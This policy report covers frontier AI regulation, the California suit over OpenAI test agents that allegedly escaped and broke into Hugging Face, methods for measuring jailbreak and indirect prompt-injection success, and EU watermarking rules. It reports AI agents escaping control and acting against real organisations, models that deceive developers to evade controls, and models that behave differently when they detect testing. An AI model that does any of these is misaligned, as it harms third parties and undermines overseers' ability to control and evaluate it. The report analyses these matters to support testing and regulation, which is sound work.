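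An earlier version of the bill would have required annual audits by independent third parties, according to LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But its definition of such incidents is narrow and mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophes. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A company whose AI agents broke into another firm and only copied data might not have to report it in California, whereas a signatory of the EU code would have five days to report a serious breach.

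### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. She thought the bill was too vague and had already agreed on changes with the legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, bring the law closer to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

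New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish and follow a framework, file disclosures and report safety incidents. The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), an AI-written article, gives the reporting deadline as 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

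New York's main addition is an office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules. The office could require companies to describe their tests in much more detail, which would make their frameworks easier to compare. It could also order particular tests if the statute gives it enough authority.

| Rule | Must the company test? | Incident deadline | Highest penalty | In effect |
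|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Yes, including adversarial testing | 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; penalties from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Only as its own framework provides | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Only as its own framework provides | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |

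### Federal pressure on the states

The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to override state AI laws. A budget bill would have banned enforcement of these laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban in July 2025. Supporters then tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill, and 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose it (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*). The defence bill became law that December without the measure.

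On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Congress or a court would have to override SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Neither appears to have done so by early December 2026.

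There is no federal testing duty to take their place. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let NIST's AI Safety Institute test their major models before and after release, and the institute's successor still tests models by agreement. In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board. Companies could face penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day under the bill, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

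### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and prevent the models from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent committee of the board oversees the process.

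The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments by promising an independent assessment of whether a company's controls work. But Trump called it only "morally binding", and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own procedures without attacking a model.

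The companies have since accepted deadlines for part of their promise, which will make it easy to check whether they keep that part. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said they would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

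### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and too little supervision. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

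The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the company reported these cases itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

Bonta brings the first claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the second under the older law of public nuisance. He brings neither directly under SB 53. On the first, he argues partly that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it tested models under strict control. On the second, he argues that the potential harm to the public outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. In effect, he is asking the court to recognise a duty of care during testing that no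 AI statute spells out. California's legislators had expressed a similar idea in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), where they wrote that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care".

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports. Other labs have had similar trouble. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has also reported a testing incident.

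This reply is of limited help to OpenAI, because if every lab knows that models can escape, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen an escape. But Anthropic did not disclose its first cases until 30 July, after the attack on Hugging Face, so they do not prove what OpenAI knew beforehand. Better evidence for Bonta would be the signs that OpenAI allegedly missed in the weeks before the attack, when its agents were already leaving the test environment.

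The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far larger if it counted a violation for every customer who read a misleading statement. An order to monitor tests and secure the test environments would probably affect OpenAI's daily work more than the penalties.

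The case also shows a problem with any law that requires realistic tests. To measure the worst a model can do, testers need a version with few safeguards, good tools and plenty of time, and that version is also the most likely to cause damage if it gets out. Such a law should therefore regulate the test environment as well as the test. The EU code partly does this by requiring isolation, but SB 53 leaves the method to the developer.

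### Should outside testing be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory outside testing argue that developers have a conflict of interest, because a developer chooses the tests, interprets the results, and loses money if it delays a release. Even an honest team may stop looking once its model has passed the tests it designed. Outsiders would bring other methods, and if the same evaluators tested several companies' models, a regulator could compare the results. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) adds that state evaluators can draw on national security expertise that companies do not have. OpenAI's own monitoring was evidently not enough in the Hugging Face case.

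The main argument against a mandate is the shortage of qualified people and methods. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body founded by leading AI developers, reports that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that the lack of technical standards can make their work inconsistent. If every developer had to hire an evaluator at once, some would hire bad ones. A poor assessment with official recognition could be worse than none, because customers and regulators might rely on it.

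Another objection is that evaluators with deep access may learn trade secrets, and each additional person with access to an unprotected model adds a risk of leaks. Some tests also produce dangerous information, for example about weapons. The code partly addresses these risks by letting companies give access on their own premises and requiring evaluators to have proper security, but such restrictions can make the evaluation less thorough.

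Testing also takes time. The code suggests 20 business days, nearly half of the about 43 that a company would have between releases if it released a major model every two months. The company could run the tests during development, but evaluators would then be testing an unfinished model. Google could absorb the delay more easily than a start-up could, which is one reason the code offers smaller firms help from the AI Office.

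For companies above California's $500 million threshold, cost seems a weak reason to avoid outside testing altogether. The shortage of good methods is a stronger objection, but mainly to a compulsory pass mark, because no one knows what score to require. Legislators could still require companies to admit qualified evaluators and publish a summary of what they find. The steady demand would also give more organisations a reason to train evaluators.

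The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, so even a good outside evaluation before release would probably not have prevented it. An inspection of the test environment might have, because inspectors would check whether agents could reach the internet and whether anyone would notice if they did. Much of that is conventional security work, and people who can do it are far easier to hire than people who can measure whether a model would help to build a weapon.

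## What adversarial tests can show a regulator

Outside testing helps a regulator only if the regulator can interpret the results. Suppose an employer uses an AI agent, a system that can use software tools as well as answer questions, to read job applications and arrange interviews. The vendor reports that attacks on the agent succeeded 1% of the time. The regulator can learn little from that figure without knowing what the attackers were trying to do, how hard they tried and who decided whether they had succeeded.

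### How an evaluation is built

Testers first choose the attacker's goal, such as making the hiring agent email other candidates' details to an applicant. They then decide what the attacker can see and change. An ordinary applicant controls only the text of one CV, but testers may also tell the attacker which tools the agent has or how its filters classified each attempt.

Next they assemble the attack set, malicious inputs that they take from earlier research, generate automatically or write for this system. An effort budget limits the time, money, computing power or number of attempts. Finally a judge, which can be a person, a simple program or another AI model, decides from each response whether the attack succeeded.

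Researchers calculate attack success rates in different ways. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a comparison of two methods of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. One method had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%, but the first had 392 responses to each request to choose from and the second had only one. The team also put each of the forbidden requests from another study to an older model, Llama 2, 50 times without a jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success.

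Judges make mistakes too. If a judge recognises a share t of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures as successes, then on average

observed rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of the successes but counts 2% of the failures as successes. The observed rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 ≈ 0.029, nearly three times the true rate. False alarms distort the figures most for well-protected systems, because almost every attack on them fails. A judge may also err more often on one model than on another, so two equally safe models can get different scores.

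One remedy for false alarms is to judge every apparently successful attack a second time. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of two Anthropic models, used this method. It does not recover successful attacks that the first judge missed.

### From one attempt to many

If each attempt on the hiring agent has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

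1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A criminal who sent a malicious CV to 100 employers using this agent would therefore have about a 63% chance of getting data from at least one of them.

Now suppose that testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. To find the highest true rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence, they solve

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01

A system with a true rate of 1% would survive all 300 attempts about one time in 20. So even a perfect score on this test does not rule out the 63% risk. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 failed attempts in a row.

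Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects the next. But a 1% average could come from 100 tasks, one on which the attack always works and 99 on which it never does. Repeating the attack 100 times on a randomly chosen task would then still have only a 1% chance of succeeding. Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises their chances, while a provider may notice the repeated attempts and ban the account. Nor can a regulator infer from the 300 failures how well an untried technique would work.

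### The US study of agent hijacking

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which shows how much the choice of attacks matters. It describes tests of an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four simulated settings, including an office and a bank. While carrying out a legitimate task in each scenario, the agent came across a hidden instruction to do something harmful, a form of indirect prompt injection.

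The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from the US and UK institutes then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on others. The strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the victim's system.

CAISI also tried five harmful tasks 25 times each. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% over all 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, four attempts would have reached 97%. The smaller increase suggests that the agent resisted some of the attacks almost every time.

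The average also combined very different harms. The agent often downloaded and ran a malicious program, but it seldom completed a task that involved stealing files and sending a ransom demand. A regulator would need the success rate for each task, because a low rate for a very damaging attack may matter more than a high rate for a harmless email.

### Two public competitions

A public competition can bring in many more attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that the company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. AI systems judged the attempts first, and experts from the UK and US institutes could review appeals. Instructions hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7%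 for attacks typed directly into the chat.

The organisers then replayed 4,700 selected attacks on 19 models. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attempt per scenario, and most did so in nearly all scenarios with ten attempts. These attacks had already worked at least once, so the rates do not measure how often an average attacker would succeed.

A second competition tested only hidden instructions. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, keep the user from noticing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed some of the time, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

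These rates are far below the 2025 rate of 27.1%, but they do not prove that agents became safer. The second competition used different scenarios, added concealment as a condition and calculated the rate differently. Its organisers divided successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2% overall. But participants submitted only a quarter of their attempts for judging, after seeing how the agent responded. Dividing successes by submissions gives 12.8%.

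Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. That claim seems too strong, since a skilled attacker with more time could do better than the average contestant. The confidence intervals also look too narrow. For agents using ordinary software tools, the attack success rate was 4.82%, with an interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The calculation appears to treat every attempt as independent, although a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. Another group of contestants could easily have produced a rate outside that range.

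### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) often reports how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a way of defeating a model's safeguards that works on many different harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the first system's safeguards and more than seven hours to break the second's. Two systems are not enough to establish a trend, but UK AISI found similarly uneven safeguards elsewhere, and it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

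Protection also varies within a single model. In a talk titled *State of Jailbreaks*, a UK AISI researcher described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A single score for the whole model would hide this gap.

The 2026 results are similar. UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to comply with harmful cyber requests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing, often within hours, and that further testing is expected to find more. The testers had help that real attackers lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and live results from its filters.

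OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured in Nvidia A100 chips, on an automated search for jailbreaks. The best jailbreak found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks before OpenAI improved its safeguards and 0% afterwards, though the 0% applies only to that jailbreak.

In the same month, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models with fixed attacks built from widely available techniques. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

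| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

### What a clean result leaves open

GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks, but UK AISI had broken the GPT-5.6 safeguards in every round. These results are compatible because UK AISI knew more about the defences and worked partly on versions that OpenAI was still repairing. It could also adapt its attacks, whereas FAR.AI's did not change in response to the model's answers.

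Adversarial tests can prove that a system has a flaw, but not that it has none. Timm and colleagues estimate that their techniques allow more than 100 million combinations. By their statistical method, even if 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%. If those attacks sampled the combinations evenly, about 400,000 working jailbreaks could remain.

A test that finds no flaws in one system is still informative if it finds flaws in others. FAR.AI's attacks broke Grok and Gemini many times, so they were strong enough to expose flaws in some models. Timm and colleagues use these attacks to define a minimum standard. A model can pass and still be insecure, but one that fails lacks protection that competitors already provide.

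The table also shows how much the result depends on the attacker's effort. For Grok 4.5, 6.3% of random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of expert-guided attacks. A company that hired weak testers or stopped early could therefore look better than one that tested thoroughly. Tests of dangerous abilities have the same problem. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* includes a 2026 finding that higher limits on computing power change how capable an agent appears.

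Regulators can limit comparisons to models tested with the same amount of effort and ask how the results changed as testers put in more. An attack that takes a specialist 40 hours is less worrying than one that takes a novice 10 minutes, even if both eventually work every time. But the time and skill an attack requires can fall quickly once somebody publishes it.

### Models that recognise a test

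A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. They scored the answers with AUROC, roughly the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than their predecessors.

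The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked. It does not show how often they consider the possibility unprompted, or whether they then change their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats these as separate questions and argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead if they do not specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

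Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they notice they are being tested. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found no model that reasoned about deliberately underperforming, but in a few cases models noticed the test and changed their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

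A model's suspicion that it is being tested mainly weakens reassuring results, because a model that refuses for that reason might still comply with a real attacker. An attack that works despite the suspicion probably exposes a real flaw. Agents are an exception, since they may take a harmful action because they think nothing in a simulation has consequences.

Testers can make their tests look more like ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, with users' permission, and had the new model write the final reply. When it checked the method on GPT-5.5, the simulated rates of prohibited content typically differed from the real rates by a factor of about 1.2. However, a random sample of conversations contains few determined attacks. Li and colleagues also found that conversations keep recognisable traces of the model that first wrote them, even after another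 model rewrites the last few replies.

Realistic tests of agents carry the danger already seen in the Hugging Face break-in. UK AISI also disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. An isolated environment is safer but may be easier for agents to recognise. In another experiment, an agent in the institute's isolated environment worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

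Regulators do not yet have a settled method to prescribe. In January 2026 CAISI (2026) asked the public how to measure the security of agents, and the evaluator Apollo Research recommended developing methods to deal with models' awareness of being tested. Until then, evaluators can at least report how often a model mentioned being tested and whether its behaviour differed when it did.

### How long a result lasts

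Developers change their models and safeguards often, and each change can make earlier results obsolete. FAR.AI's experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model was about as vulnerable or more vulnerable in the other four areas. After UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

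Giving a model new tools can also change how often attacks succeed. In the 2026 competition, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.9% of the time when it used ordinary software tools and 16.2% when it operated a computer through the screen. A vendor that gave its hiring agent control of a web browser could not rely on tests from before the change.

A test result can also become outdated even if the system doesn't change, because attackers improve. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

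Developers can easily rerun old attacks after every update. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Such comparisons show whether a developer has fixed known weaknesses, but a familiar set of attacks can miss many others, as the rise from 11% to 81% in CAISI's study shows. Gray Swan therefore hopes to supply new results every quarter.

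Attacks on one company's model can help test another's. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that attacks that beat robust models often work on weaker ones, but attacks that beat weaker models seldom work on robust ones. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. A regulator that collected successful attacks on the most robust models would have a demanding test for the rest, as long as it kept the collection secret.

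### What a regulator could ask for

Companies currently report their results in different forms. VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published success rates for four kinds of agent use, while OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 gave no such breakdown and did not show how the rates changed over repeated attempts. A regulator could ask every company for the same information:

- **Goal and access.** What the attackers tried to achieve, what they knew, and which safeguards were switched on.
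- **Effort budget.** The hours of expert work, number of attempts and computing power, with the results at several levels of effort.
- **Adaptive attackers.** At least one team that knew the defences and could redesign its attacks, the condition that exposed the weak image defences in 2018. It should test its attacks on tasks that it did not use to develop them.
- **Rates and uncertainty.** A success rate for each harmful task, after one attempt and after many, with confidence intervals that allow for a small number of attackers or tasks.
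- **Judging errors.** How often people disagreed with an automated judge on this particular model.
- **Triggers for retesting.** A new model, tool or safeguard, a newly published attack that works on similar systems, or a fixed date if nothing else has changed.

For the hiring agent, the vendor might report that two specialists with full knowledge of the defences each spent 40 hours trying to extract other candidates' details, and that all 3,000 attempts failed. If the attempts were varied enough to count as independent, the success rate for attacks of that kind would probably be below 0.1%. The vendor would also promise to repeat the test before giving the agent a new tool.

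The regulator could then set a minimum without deciding what rate is safe. For example, it could require that no widely available attack work reliably on requests for help with weapons. Two of the four models in FAR.AI's test already met that condition for the attacks it tried, so other developers would struggle to argue that the requirement is impossible to meet.

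## The EU marking duty takes effect, 2024 to December 2026

The EU's rules on synthetic content, like its rules on adversarial testing, set no maximum failure rate. Article 50 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of generative AI to mark what their systems produce. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to new systems and since 2 December 2026 to systems that were on the market before August. Most of the practical detail is in a voluntary code of practice that independent experts completed in June 2026.

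### Who must mark and who must label

Article 50(2) covers providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text. They must mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that AI generated or manipulated it. Their marking and detection must together meet four criteria, which Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, explain roughly as follows:

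- **Effective:** people can obtain a detection result and understand it.
- **Reliable:** the detector correctly separates the provider's content from other content when nobody has altered it.
- **Robust:** detection still works after ordinary processing and resists attempts to remove or forge the mark.
- **Interoperable:** detection works across different companies' systems.

"Robust" has a wider meaning here than in Article 15, which treats deliberate attacks as a matter of cybersecurity.

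Providers must meet these criteria only as far as technically feasible, and they may take account of the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. This qualification matters most for text, because thorough rewriting can remove a text watermark. A provider whose mark is removed this way has not necessarily broken the law.

The duty also exempts output to the extent that a system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's material or its meaning, according to Search Engine Journal's *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*. Correcting commas in a letter would normally be exempt, but writing a new letter from three notes would not.

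Article 50(4) separately requires deployers to label deep fakes and some published text. A deep fake is an AI-generated or manipulated image, audio recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The text rule covers writing published to inform people about matters of public interest.

Suppose a news site generates a realistic picture of a flooded street in Lyon to illustrate an AI-written article on flood defences. The developer of the image generator must mark the file, and the site must label the picture as AI-generated no later than when readers first see it. An invisible mark from the developer does not fulfil the site's duty. The article needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A picture of a dragon over Lyon would probably not need a label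 either, since DLA Piper (2026) reports that content showing impossible creatures or defying physics counts as unrealistic.

The exception for reviewed text is hard to police. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) notes that under the code, a publisher must identify who holds editorial responsibility and document how it organises reviews, but need not record each review. Without such records, an authority would struggle to prove that nobody had read a particular article.

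The EU offers a free labelling icon, in three versions, with the letters "AI". In tests across several member states, people noticed and understood the icon significantly better when it included a word such as "modified". Audio deep fakes can begin with a short spoken notice. Satire and other evidently creative works need only a disclosure that does not spoil the work.

The Digital Omnibus gave providers of existing systems four extra months but left the deployers' date unchanged. Between August and December, a news site could therefore have to label a deep fake made with a generator that did not yet mark its files. Deep fakes created before 2 August need no label, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50*.

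### From the first draft to the final code

The AI Office appointed six independent experts to lead the drafting of the code. They published drafts in December 2025 and March 2026, and the final version on 10 June, less than eight weeks before the duty began.

*First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, December 2025) proposed several layers of marking without fixing a number, and asked for advice on software code and very short texts. *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, March 2026) set the minimum at two layers and made voluntary whatever the drafters thought went beyond the Act.

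| Issue | First draft | Second draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of marking | Several | At least two | At least two, with exceptions |
| Metadata | Signed | Signed and time-stamped | Signed and time-stamped |
| Very short text | Open question | Exempt if a watermark would be unreliable | Exempt below 200 tokens |
| Marking built into the model | Required of companies that supply models to other providers | Encouraged | Encouraged |
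| Signed certificate of origin for text | Required | Encouraged | Dropped |
| Marking tools from other companies | Allowed if they comply with the code | Allowed if their makers have joined the code and shown that the tools comply | Allowed, but the signatory stays responsible |

The experts also softened two requirements that the table leaves out. Fingerprints and logs, which the first draft required "where necessary", became optional. The second draft required images, audio and video to carry an additional watermark that anyone could read, but in the final code this is only one of several ways to make detection interoperable. Freshfields, however, considers the final interoperability rule stricter because it sets a deadline.

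The decision not to require marking inside the model could cause trouble for small companies. The usual text watermarks work by influencing the model's choice of words, which a start-up that rents a model over the internet often cannot do. As the provider of its own chatbot, however, the start-up has to mark the output. If its supplier does not watermark the text, the start-up must find a tool that can do so afterwards or change suppliers.

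### Two layers, with exceptions for text and closed products

Under the final code, images, audio, video and text in a file such as a PDF need at least two layers of marking. One is metadata recording that AI generated or manipulated the content. The provider must sign and time-stamp this metadata so that tampering can be detected. The other layer is an imperceptible watermark. The code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that fits the code's description.

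A single layer of marking is enough in two situations. Free-form text, such as an answer in a chat window, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Some physical products also need only one layer if their output is mainly instructive and cannot leave the device. An example might be a factory machine that explains its controls in a synthetic voice and cannot export the recording.

The quality criteria apply to all the layers together. This makes the rule workable for pictures, because a watermark may survive a screenshot that removes the metadata. A chat answer has no second layer, even though text is the hardest kind of content to watermark.

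The code requires watermarks on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. Bontcheva and colleagues judge that current techniques offer a basic level of reliability at that length, and expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. Their reliability estimate is plausible for ordinary prose, but watermarks are much weaker in factual text, so detectors are likely to miss them in many of the factual answers that providers must mark.

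The 200-token threshold also leaves out most product reviews, comments and social media posts. If someone used a chatbot to write thousands of fake 80-word reviews, the code would not require anyone to watermark them.

Signatories must also try to preserve existing metadata when a user uploads a marked file for editing. They may not offer tools for removing marks, and their terms of use must forbid customers from tampering with the metadata. A developer that releases a model under an open-source licence only has to recommend this in the documentation.

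### Detectors and who may use them

Signatories must provide a detector for every marking technique they use, because a mark is useful only to people who can read it. The detector can be software, an online service or a public specification from which others can build their own.

Detection is normally free. A signatory with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee if its detector is expensive to run and a single user sends a very large number of requests. Even then, detection remains free for regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil society groups.

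People may want to check unpublished articles or private photographs, so a detection service must delete the content immediately after checking it. The service may keep minimal records, such as traffic logs, for a limited time to prevent abuse. On request, it must supply a signed result with the time and a hash of the content, which would let somebody prove later what result a particular file received.

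A provider may restrict its detector for free-form text to verified experts, because the results may be misleading. This reduces the risk of the public misusing weak evidence, but a university could then check a student's essay with a detector that the accused student might be unable to use. The code allows this restriction only until better text detectors become the state of the art, but sets no end date.

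### What "robust" requires

Bontcheva and colleagues list the ordinary changes that marks should withstand. For pictures and sound, these include compression, cropping, screenshots, pitch changes, and filming a screen with a camera. For text, they include swapping words, paraphrasing, and translating into another language and back.

Current watermarks cannot meet the text requirements if these are read literally. Anthropic acknowledges that paraphrasing or translation may make its mark undetectable, and Zhang and colleagues removed several text watermarks in their experiments with little loss of quality. Signatories can still comply because the code, like the Act, requires robustness only to the extent technically feasible.

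Each signatory prepares a threat assessment for deliberate attacks. The signatory chooses the attacks it considers plausible, given the type of content, how people will share it and the mark, and then tests whether its marks resist copying, removal, regeneration and modification. A company that generates realistic news-style video might plan for forgers who transfer its watermark to genuine footage, while one that generates background music might reasonably consider that unlikely.

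The test measures error rates, but the code sets no maximum. Until there are recognised benchmarks, signatories use their own, and outside testers are optional. Two companies could therefore choose different attacks, report incomparable figures and both claim to comply. To interpret an error rate, as with an attack success rate, a regulator would need to know how hard the attackers tried and whether they knew the marking scheme.

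### Interoperable detection by February 2027

At present, someone who finds an unlabelled picture without metadata has to try one company's watermark detector after another. This is slow, and it also increases the number of false alarms. If a newsroom checks a genuine photograph with 50 detectors, each with an independent false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

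or about 5%. With a rate of 1% per detector, it would be about 39%.

Signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027. They can do so in any of four ways:

- adopt a common access method that sends each query to the relevant detectors;
- add a publicly readable "signpost" to the content that identifies the right detector;
- run a shared detector with other signatories, which any further signatory may join;
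- use another solution that works about as well.

The signpost would avoid most of the extra false alarms, since the newsroom would need only one detector. But anyone can read it, which may make it easier to find and remove. The code requires that the signpost not weaken the other watermarks in the file. A common access method that queried every company would be faster than trying the detectors by hand but would produce just as many false alarms.

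The four options may also be incompatible. If one group of companies builds a shared detector and another relies on signposts, a newsroom will need to use both. Signatories have agreed to cooperate on common standards and to adopt them as they emerge.

### The guidelines and the advantages of signing

The Commission approved the text of its Article 50 guidelines on 20 July 2026, 13 days before the duty began. The guidelines deal with scope, which the code's drafters had left to the Commission. They exclude source code and short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters from the marking duty. According to Tech Policy Press, they also cover Article 50's other duties, which concern systems such as virtual assistants, AI agents and emotion recognition.

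The guidelines did not formally apply in August. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) specified that they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. Companies could plan with the English text in the meantime, but they had less than two weeks before the first deadline. By early November, the web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) offered translations and described the guidelines as adopted.

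The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, also found the code adequate. Signatories can therefore use its measures to show compliance throughout the EU. The Commission's question-and-answer document *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* says that enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow the code. However, signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

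A company that does not sign the code has to prove that its own methods are adequate, and the authorities of different member states will each assess them. The maker of a small image generator sold in ten countries might have to explain its watermark ten times and could receive conflicting answers. This gives companies a strong practical reason to sign, even though the code is voluntary.

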